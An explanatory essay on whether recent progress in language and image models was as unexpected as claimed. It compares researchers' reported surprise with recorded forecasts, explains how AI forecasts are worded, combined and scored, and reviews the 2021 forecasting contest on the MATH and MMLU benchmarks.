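# Was recent progress in language and image models as unexpected as claimed?

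## What was said to be surprising, and to whom?

Language and image models improved quickly between 2020 and 2023. Many AI researchers said afterwards that the improvement had surprised them, and some gave this as a reason for governments to act soon. Others replied that an informed person had little reason to be surprised. Most people on both sides were speaking from memory, but some forecasters had recorded their expectations in advance during those years, often with dates and probabilities. Their records make it possible to check the claim.

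Surprise can be measured by comparing an outcome with a forecast recorded beforehand. The less probability the forecast gave to the outcome, the larger the surprise. By this measure, an event is a large surprise to a forecaster who gave it a 1 in 50 chance and hardly any surprise to one who gave it even odds. A person's statement afterwards that a system astonished them is weaker evidence, best called reported surprise.

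### The systems and the tests

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, how likely that piece is to come next. Developers adjust the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until the estimates fit a huge body of text, much of it from the web. To write, the program picks a probable next piece, adds it to the text and starts again. A text-to-image model takes a written description and produces a picture to match, having learned from a great many pictures with captions. The releases that people argue about fall within about three years:

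- 2020: GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters from OpenAI, a San Francisco company.
- January 2021: DALL-E, OpenAI's first text-to-image model.
- January 2022: InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model with extra training to follow instructions.
- March 2022: Chinchilla, a language model from Google's laboratory DeepMind. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced it, and it outscored Gopher, a much larger DeepMind model.
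- April and May 2022: the text-to-image models DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) and Imagen (Google).
- June 2022: Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text.
- August 2022: Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone could download.
- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI built on GPT-3.5, an update of GPT-3.
- March 2023: GPT-4, OpenAI's next large language model.

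A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Most of the argument about language models is based on two benchmarks.

MMLU tests knowledge with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered the questions, many of them from practice exams, for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk got 34.5%. The team estimated expert performance at 89.8% without having a group of experts take the test. They combined the scores of 95th-percentile candidates on real exams (about 87% for the US medical licensing exam) with educated guesses for subjects that had no such data, so the estimate represents a different specialist in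 each subject. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while a version with 13 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing. UnifiedQA, a smaller model than the full GPT-3 that its developers had tuned for answering questions, scored 48.9%.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a test of problem-solving with 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. The model has to produce the answer itself, and a program checks only whether the final answer matches, so a good argument with a slip at the end gets no credit. For comparison, six university students tried 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. They got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right. The student who got 8 (40%) does not like mathematics, while one of the two who got 18 (90%) had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad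 and lost marks only to arithmetic errors. The human sample was small, but the language models of early 2021 were clearly far behind, scoring between 3.0% and 6.9%.

### The case for surprise

Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker who works on risks from AI, made the claim in its strongest form in August 2023. In *Language models surprised us*, an essay she drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that press coverage gave the impression that language models had taken the world completely by surprise. She agreed with that impression ("Actually, yes") and included machine-learning researchers and experienced forecasters, as well as the public, among those surprised.

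She had three kinds of evidence. In contests, forecasters had predicted scores on MMLU and MATH that turned out to be too low. In surveys, researchers had estimated when AI would reach various milestones, and it reached some of them years earlier than estimated. She also drew on what researchers had said in public or told her privately, which she labelled "anecdata". The contests and surveys recorded predictions in advance, while the anecdata consists entirely of reported surprise, though it includes reports from some of the best-known researchers in the field.

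Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind these systems, was among those surprised. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that he had not expected such large gains from combining methods that were not in themselves revolutionary with very large amounts of data and computing power. The gains had "caught many experts like myself off-guard". He had once thought human-level AI plausible somewhere between a few decades and a century away, and now put it between a few years and a couple of decades. *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, on his website, attributes his surprise to "the giant leap realized by systems such as ChatGPT".

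That is serious testimony from someone well placed to know, but it is hard to score as a forecast. He attached no probabilities to the old range and didn't say when he held it. The range also concerns human-level AI, which he agreed had not arrived, and a fairly modest surprise can change a person's estimate of a distant date by many years.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was more emphatic. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 episode of her podcast, Amy Jo Kim asked him what frightened him about AI. He said he had grown up with rigid machines that failed on a single typing error, and had felt that machines would take "hundreds of years" to approach a human mind. He said the accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard".

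Cotra quotes this passage but leaves out a sentence about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the programs that later beat leading players of Go. Hofstadter was describing a belief that had been weakening for decades, and he told Kim that certain systems had begun to give him pause perhaps 20 years earlier. A commenter in the online discussion *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quoted passages from a 2019 book by Melanie Mitchell, who was present when Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers "I am terrified" in May 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. He also admitted to having been "dead wrong" about chess, having speculated in print in 1979 that no program would beat everyone at the game unless it was generally intelligent. Hofstadter is therefore a good example of an expert who kept expecting too little, but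 his change of mind is much weaker evidence that there was anything special about 2022 and 2023.

These accounts give the views of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, at second hand. Bengio told the senators that Hinton had shortened his time frame in the same way, and that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients for human-level AI were probably already known. Hofstadter told Kim about an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that the new systems might matter as much as the wheel. These remarks are about how soon human-level AI might arrive and how much the new systems might matter. We can't tell from them which result Hinton had thought unlikely, or how unlikely he had thought it.

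### Davis's dissent

A year before Cotra's essay, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis argued nearly the opposite. *What has surprised me in computer technology* (Davis, 2022) responds to friends who held that anyone in 1980 or 1990 who heard about DALL-E 2, GPT-3 or Google's conversational model LaMDA would have been flabbergasted and would have concluded that machines must be close to human intelligence. Davis thought that a fair demonstration, including the weird failures, would have impressed his younger self, who would still have seen a long way to go. He thought he would have been startled, however, by how the systems were built, as programs that begin as nearly blank slates and learn from vast quantities of data.

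This is the reverse of Bengio's view that the method was ordinary and the results unexpected. Both men may be reporting accurately, because how much a result surprises someone depends on what they have already accepted. Bengio had worked on learning machines since the 1980s. Davis had not at all anticipated that learning from large collections of text would beat hand-built symbolic reasoning, a contest he considered decided by 2000, and he wrote that after this one big shock most individual successes added little to his surprise.

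Davis and Cotra also disagree less than it seems. Davis compared 2022 with what people expected in 1980 and 1990, while Cotra compared 2022 and 2023 with what people expected a year or two before. The same person could have thought in 1990 that fluent machines were quite possible by 2022, and in 2021 that they were still five years away. Davis was also writing on 14 June 2022, before Minerva, ChatGPT or GPT-4 existed.

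Davis's own list of surprises includes an awkward item, a language model's success on the Winograd Schema Challenge. The challenge asks which noun a pronoun refers to, in sentences where changing one word changes the answer. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy; if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Davis had been "loudly assuring everyone" he knew that the challenge would remain unsolved until researchers returned to knowledge-based methods. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan emailed him that a language model had reached 75%, and Davis jumped out of his seat. By the time of the essay, the best systems scored over 90%, and he conceded that he had been "way overconfident".

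Davis also reported the obvious objection, that he was jaded and a victim of hindsight, and allowed that it might be partly true. In his defence he pointed to the rest of his list. He remembered being astonished by web search in 1995 and by IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so he did not find everything obvious in hindsight. This supports him a little, but it doesn't establish what he would have said in 1990 about GPT-3.

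### ChatGPT and four kinds of surprise

Claims of surprise are hard to assess partly because people can misjudge different things: what a system will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, how many people will use it, or how much companies will spend on it. With ChatGPT, for example, someone could have predicted one of these well and another badly.

Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of the people who made it. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's raw abilities didn't "differ substantially" from those of the earlier models on standard benchmarks, but that it was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on getting models to do what users want, also said it was not fundamentally more capable than what they already had. Its gains came from training on conversations and on human ratings of its replies.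 Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said the team hadn't wanted to oversell it as a big advance, though he added that the conversational data had helped more than they expected.

Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. People who dated the leap to that day were going by when they first encountered the technology. If they had last looked at language models in 2020, or never, they saw two years of progress in one evening, which would feel like a jump however smoothly the abilities had grown. This matters for interpreting Bengio's phrase about a giant leap by "systems such as ChatGPT", because his written testimony credits the leap to scale, and that explanation fits the whole run of models since GPT-3 far better than it fits one product.

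ChatGPT's popularity did surprise its makers. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the number of users was a surprise "for all of us", and that people who work on such models every day forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. Leike said he still didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread. The team had some reason for low expectations. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, Meta had withdrawn another project, Galactica, after three days, and some OpenAI employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring.

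The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted an account in which an employee described a staff betting pool on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president then announced a million users within five days, so every guess was too low by at least a factor of ten. One employee's recollection is weak evidence, but it is better than most of the reported surprise about ability, because the guesses were numerical and were made before the outcome was known. Estimates of later user numbers differ. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cited estimates of 100 million users in January, while Khaleej Times cited two people with knowledge of the figures who put the total at more than 30 million after two months.

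Investment followed the growth in users, and by February 2023 MIT Technology Review was describing a $10 billion deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, which was building the technology into Office and its search engine. Cotra expected spending to cause the next round of surprise. In the Planned Obsolescence essay, she predicted that the largest training run, the computation that produces a single model, would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025, far above what the participants in one forecasting tournament expected even for 2030. A forecaster may know exactly what a model of a given size will do and still get the year wrong, because they didn't expect a company to pay for that size so soon.

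The surprise at abilities was still real. GPT-4 was a more capable model, and Cotra had spoken to many researchers who were surprised by its programming and reasoning even after using the free ChatGPT. But in early 2023 people were reacting to a mixture of ability, date, popularity and cost, and they can't neatly separate these in memory.

### Why a written forecast is better evidence

Davis can be "quite certain" of only one surprise on his list, online video, because around 1984 he told his wife that they would not live to see anything like it, and she likes to remind him. With GPT-3 he has only his sense of what he would have thought. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having half expected it, which makes it seem less surprising than it was. Retelling can also exaggerate the surprise, since "I never saw it coming" is a better story than "it came somewhat sooner than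 I would have guessed", and more persuasive to a Senate committee. An outside reader can't tell whether a given memory understates or overstates the surprise.

Reported surprise also comes from a selected group, because journalists and senators are more interested in researchers who have changed their minds than in those who expected roughly this much progress. Someone may also be amazed by a result they had never considered, which doesn't mean they had thought it improbable. A forecast with a date and a probability removes most of these doubts, provided that someone keeps a record of the wrong forecasts as well as the right ones. For this reason, Cotra urged researchers to register their expectations for the next couple of years.

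A written prediction can still be too loosely worded to test. When Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, they wrote that making existing models bigger would not by itself solve it "in the foreseeable future". If the trend with size held, a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%, which is more than 10<sup>23</sup> times the size of GPT-3. To a reader in 2021 that must have sounded like a prediction of slow progress, and Cotra took it to imply that good scores would take a while. But the team also wrote that large strides would need new algorithms, and gave no estimate of when those might come. If a model did well a year later with the help of a new training method, a critic could say the prediction had failed and the team could say it had been confirmed. To prevent this, they would have had to give a score, a date and a probability.

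## How are forecasts of AI capabilities made and scored?

A forecast that gives a score, a date and a probability can be checked only if people can agree afterwards on what happened. Much of the work is therefore deciding exactly what to forecast, before anyone gives a number.

### Writing the question

Early AI forecasts had a poor record. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* that this was partly because the forecasts' targets were vague. Most forecasters had tried to predict when general machine intelligence would arrive, and there is no agreed way to measure it. A benchmark score is a better target, but the question writer still has to specify which systems count, what help they may use, whose reported score to trust and when to check it. The rules of one prediction market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath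 by December 31st 2025?*, cover all of this for a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, as well as what happens if the score falls exactly on the boundary between two answers.

Small changes in a forecast's wording can change which event it predicts. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on risks from AI, both estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In the discussion under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, a commenter pointed out that their statements didn't quite match, because one concerned an AI built before the contest and the other a capability existing by the end of the year. A system finished in October 2025 could satisfy the second statement but not the first.

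Survey questions are often looser. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers several times when various tasks will become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. Such forecasts are hard to score because a task may be feasible even if nobody has done it. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) counted only public achievements, and his 90% interval for the number of milestones met was still 7 to 15 out of 32.

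### Choosing the forecasters

Most recorded forecasts of AI progress come from surveys, paid contests, crowd platforms or bets. These differ mainly in who makes the forecasts and what they gain by being right.

| Method | Who takes part | What accuracy earns |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | People the organisers pick, usually published researchers | Usually nothing |
| Paid contest | Recruits and volunteers, often practised forecasters | Money, under a scoring rule |
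| Crowd platform | Anyone who signs up | A public record, sometimes prizes |
| Bet | People who already disagree | The stake, and some reputation |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for AI Impacts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and warned that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Most people invited to such surveys don't reply. For the newest round, which ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard back from about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They also suspected that they had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the academic venues that supplied the names. This matters because people at those companies see new models first.

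Organisers of forecasting contests pay for accuracy and can choose which groups of forecasters to compare. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2021. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on short-range questions) and domain experts (here, people chosen for their knowledge of AI research).

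Crowd platforms such as Metaculus let anyone forecast and keep a public record of how each person did. In many tournaments, the site hides the crowd's forecast at first, because copying it would earn a decent score. Prizes can also distort forecasts. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total score. A certain total of 10 would earn a share proportional to 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 would earn a share proportional to 200 on average, so a forecaster could gain by gambling. Metaculus considers the method essentially honest only when there are many independent questions, because luck then evens out and there is little to gain from gambling.

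Judging forecasters by profit also discourages long-term questions, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Scoring Rules*. Bets also reveal very little about what each side thinks. If two people bet at even odds, an onlooker learns only that one puts the chance above 50% and the other below it, which could mean 51% and 49% or 95% and 5%.

### Asking for a number

A forecaster can give a probability for a yes-or-no event or a full distribution, which spreads the probability over every value that a score or date might take. Distributions handle near misses better. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in a survey report also called *Forecasting AI Progress*, imagine a forecaster who thinks an event is likely to happen by 7 July 2020, but it happens on 14 July. The forecaster would be wrong on a yes-or-no question, whereas a distribution over dates would show that they were off by a week.

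Few people can write down a whole probability distribution, so survey organisers ask for three points on it and fit a curve. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with only two adjustable numbers, which usually can't match three points exactly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%.

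The wording of the question affects the forecast much more than the curve does. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions ask about the same event, so the answers should trace out the same curve. But the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.

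The raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates show the same effect without any curve fitting. The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, but 30% when they were asked for the chance within 20 years. Zhang and colleagues had also found the effect in 2019, with timelines 57% shorter when they fixed the probabilities and asked for years. The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. Levermore compared ten from the 2016 survey and found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate answers, so they give both equal weight.

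The gap is even larger when the question is about occupations instead of tasks. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. This makes little sense, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to, and others may have become more cautious after first thinking through particular jobs. The gap persists in the newest round, where Portfolio gives the two dates as 2042 and 2098. A reader could therefore conclude that the same researchers expect human-level AI soon or not for generations, depending on which question a newspaper quoted.

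A careless summary can also misstate what a forecast means. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this wording because panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later pick each scenario as the best match. A panellist who was sure that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" had to enter the same number as one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would. The institute then revised its report.

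### Combining the answers

A forecast attributed to "experts" is usually some kind of average, and the choice of average matters. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated how many years it would take for full automation of all occupations to reach a 50% chance. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few respondents gave enormous numbers.

Averaging probabilities avoids that problem, but the result barely depends on how extreme the low ones are. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%, with a mean of 5.5%. If the more doubtful one says 0.1% instead, a tenfold drop, the mean only falls to 5.05%. If we combine the forecasts with the geometric mean of their odds, the same change lowers the result from 3.2% to 1.0%. Whether that is better depends on whether the doubter has good reason to be so sure or is just overconfident.

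Adamczewski reanalyzed the same 2023 answers, taking medians and pooling tasks with occupations, and got a 50% date of 2073, decades from both published dates. He also found that many respondents put the probability of occupations being automated by 2080 near 0%, while many others put it near 100%. Averaging the two groups gives a forecast that hardly anyone made, so it is hard to say whom a given outcome would surprise.

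The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an open web survey, takes the median of respondents' medians. Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and it has also used a second method that gives more weight to people with good track records and pushes the result away from 50%. When Metaculus reviewed its own AI questions, it found that the second method did better on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on numerical ones.

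### Ruling on the result

The resolution of a forecasting question is the official ruling on what happened. In August 2023 researchers reported that GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that can write short programs, run them and read the output, scored 84.3% on MATH. The official best score on 30 June, achieved without running programs, had been 69.6%. In an online discussion of the MATH forecasts, a reader asked whether the higher score didn't count, since nothing in the text of the Metaculus question excluded it.

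Someone who had helped collect MATH's human scores replied that a no-calculator rule had existed since early 2022 in a comment under an older Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021). They also defended the rule, since the students who tried the problems had no calculators and the big American school contests ban them. They argued that with a program, a model can try a thousand possible answers and keep the one that works, so its score mostly shows that it can set up a simple script. They did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams behind it allow them.

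Another commenter thought the distinction was artificial, because the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model and a neural network could in principle contain a calculator. The reply was that exams that ban calculators still allow mental arithmetic.

The rule is sensible, but forecasters shouldn't have to find it in the comments under a different question. The ruling could easily have changed whether the crowd's forecast looked too high or too low. In the forecast shown on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, so the official result of 69.6% was slightly lower than the crowd expected. The code-interpreter result missed the June deadline, but if it had arrived two months earlier and counted, the same forecast would have looked too low. The terms of a public bet, discussed in *A model/ensemble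 of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, avoided the problem by ruling out calculators from the start.

### Scoring

Two formulas do most of the work for yes-or-no questions. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster gave the event, and let *y* be 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Logarithmic score = −log<sub>2</sub>(probability given to what actually happened)

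Lower is better for both scores, which are averaged over many questions. The logarithmic score is measured in bits if it uses base 2, where one bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the formulas to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952.

As an invented example, suppose that Ana gives a model a 10% chance of passing some exam this year and Ben gives it 50%.

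| | Ana (10%) | Ben (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes: Brier score | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Model passes: logarithmic score | 3.3 bits | 1 bit |
| Model fails: Brier score | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Model fails: logarithmic score | 0.15 bits | 1 bit |

If the model passes, Ana's surprise is slightly greater than if she had flipped three heads in a row. Halving an outcome's probability adds one bit of surprise, so an Olympiad gold would have been one bit more surprising to Christiano, who gave it 8%, than to Yudkowsky, who gave it 16%.

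The logarithmic score measures large surprises better than the Brier score, which can't go above 1. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 10 bits. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it aims to be accurate on events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. But a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so the site doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

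It may seem simpler to give people credit equal to the probability they put on the right answer. Metaculus shows the trouble with this by asking for the chance of rolling a six. An honest forecaster says 17% and earns 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% earns 0.80. A scoring rule is called proper if nobody can expect to gain by misstating their belief, and both formulas above pass that test. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If someone believes *b* but says *p*, they expect to score

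*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

and the only part they control, (*p* − *b*)², is smallest when *p* = *b*.

Two reference values help in reading a Brier score. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, because they are off by 0.5 whatever happens and the score squares the error. Someone who picks probabilities at random between 0 and 1 does worse, averaging about 0.33, because the lucky extreme guesses don't make up for the unlucky ones. The averages of *p*² and (1 − *p*)² over that range are both 1/3.

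When the answer is a number, such as a benchmark score, the simplest check is the percentile at which the outcome fell:

Percentile = 100 × *F*(outcome)

where *F*(outcome) is the probability that the forecast gave to a result no higher than the actual one. An outcome at the 95th percentile means that the forecaster saw only a 5% chance of anything higher. The crowd's MATH forecast put the official result just below its 25th percentile. To turn a whole distribution into one number, analysts often use the continuous ranked probability score, which amounts to asking "will the result be below *x*?" for every possible *x* and adding up the Brier scores.

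Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen. About 70% of the events they call 70% likely should occur, half of all outcomes should fall between their 25th and 75th percentiles, and one in twenty should land above the 95th. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the result.

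### What a good forecast has to beat

A useful forecast has to beat a guess that takes little thought. The easiest such guess to beat is answering 50% every time, which always gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Metaculus reported that its crowd scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. But beating 0.25 isn't always impressive. If three in ten events on a list happen, someone who knew only that fact and answered 30% every time would score 0.21.

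For benchmarks, the least a forecast should beat is "no change", the assumption that the best score stays where it is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 55% at the time of the forecasts. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%, so the forecast missed by 7 points, while "no change" would have missed by 26. But OpenAI's model o3 raised the best score to 71.7%, and "no change" from there would have missed by only 9. Moving the starting point by a few weeks can therefore decide whether the forecasters seem to have done much better than "no change".

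Trend extrapolation is usually harder to beat. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that a machine would pass the human champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this the most noteworthy example of the method in AI. Trend extrapolation needs a long, steady series of data, which a new benchmark doesn't have, and the forecaster has to choose what to plot. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, extrapolated MATH scores by model size rather than time.

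### How much a miss can show

Suppose the event Ana gave a 10% chance happens. Her forecast looks worse than Ben's 50%, but events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If she and Ben give the same answers to ten such questions and one event occurs, her average Brier score is 0.09 and his is 0.25. His score is better than hers only if more than three of the ten events happen. One miss is a reason to trust her a little less, but it would take several to show that her 10% was wrong.

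Luck can affect a forecaster's score a lot, even over a few dozen questions. Metaculus simulated the outcomes of its 64 AI questions, assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and in nearly a quarter of the runs the crowd scored worse than its actual score of 0.207. The simulation treated the questions as independent. If many of them depended on the same few developments, luck could have moved the score further in either direction.

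The outcomes of AI forecasting questions often share causes. Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance to each of three events: a model passes a mathematics exam, another passes a physics exam, and a third reaches 50% on MATH. If the events are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000, or 10 bits of surprise, so seeing them all happen would be strong reason to doubt her judgement. But suppose all three happen if a new way of training models to reason in steps works, and none happens otherwise. If she gave that method a 10% chance of working, the chance of all three is 1 in 10, or 3.3 bits, and she has made one mistake rather than three.

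The same thing happens when one contest covers several years of the same benchmark. If scores jump unexpectedly in the first year, forecasts made before the jump will probably be too low for later years too, even though the forecasters missed only one jump. For this reason, Metaculus often gives closely related questions less weight in its tournaments.

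## How far off were the forecasting contests on language benchmarks?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The contest asked forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks that members of the group had helped create, as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters gave probability distributions, which Hypermind combined into a crowd forecast.

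The contest also covered two vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 is a collection of short video clips, and a program has to recognise what is happening in each. The other uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and measures how often a program still names the object correctly after someone has altered the picture slightly to fool it. Steinhardt counted the CIFAR-10 test as a measure of robustness, which matters for safety, and the contest's other three benchmarks as measures of capability.

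| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Both large misses were on language. The crowd was nearly right about video and slightly too optimistic about altered images, so it did not underestimate progress on every benchmark. But only two benchmarks tested vision, and one of those measured robustness, so we can't conclude that vision in general was easier to forecast.

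The crowd's 90% intervals contained both vision results but neither language result. If a forecaster is well calibrated and the questions are independent, at least two of four results will fall outside such intervals about 5% of the time. The two misses suggest that the crowd was poorly calibrated, but they aren't strong evidence, especially since the questions weren't really independent. Anything that improves language models in general is likely to raise both MATH and MMLU scores.

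When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The crowd expected it to rise about 6 points in the first year, but it rose 43. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of the forecasters thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The crowd's forecasts were still more accurate than predicting no change, which would have missed by 43 points on MATH and about 18 on MMLU.

The crowd expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the best system reached roughly the 2025 figure three years early.

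The crowd's first miss was partly bad luck. Google published Minerva's 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the previous best as 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high. But the crowd's original forecast for the following year would still have been far too low, at 21% against an outcome of 69.6%.

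### What did AI researchers expect?

Steinhardt, the professor who commissioned the crowd's forecasts, didn't register one of his own in 2021, but he did write down his reaction. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, and he called the predicted rise past 50% by 2025 "wild". He wasn't sure that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. Progress turned out to be faster than the crowd had predicted.

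Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, because he thought he generally expected faster progress than they did. He recalled that at least one person had called MATH a pointless dataset because it was too far beyond what models could do. His suspicion is plausible, but he had no recorded forecasts from other researchers to check it against, and he later described the expert "forecasts" he had in mind as informal hallway conversations.

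Later accounts of the contest often miss this distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that Steinhardt's experiment found that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the 2021 contest under the claim that experts "dramatically underestimated" progress, and repeats that experts did even worse than the forecasters immediately after giving 2023 results that suggest the opposite. The 2021 contest is good evidence that a crowd of paid forecasters was surprised, but its only evidence about researchers is one professor's written reaction and his impression of his colleagues.

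### Was Hypermind to blame?

Perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000, spread over four years and shared among 60 to 70 people, or about $80 per person. The later years paid more, and only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for 2022, split among six questions, including two about computing power. If the questions had equal shares, an average participant could expect about $8 for a forecast of MATH in June 2022, too little for most people to spend a day reading papers.

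Another problem was that Hypermind's software capped how wide a distribution forecasters could enter for some questions, so people who were very unsure had to appear surer than they were. Such a cap makes results more likely to fall outside the interval. But it doesn't explain why the middle of the MATH forecast was so far off, because limiting the width doesn't push the middle down.

One experienced participant, who had predicted even slower progress on MATH than the crowd, complained about the cap on distribution width at the time and reassessed its effect after the results. Their forecast for the 2022 MATH question hadn't reached the maximum width. They would probably have put more weight on high scores if the software had let them combine several curves, but they were 90% sure that the actual result, 50.3%, would still have been above their 95th percentile. For MMLU, they saw a 40% chance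 that wider distributions would have brought the result inside their 90% interval. The cap therefore plausibly explains some of the MMLU miss but little of the MATH miss.

Steinhardt also bought a separate forecast, which is better evidence because its error is hard to blame on the prize money or the software. He paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Its members used different software, which had no cap and let them choose any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so these well-paid specialists had seen only about a 25% chance of a higher score four years later.

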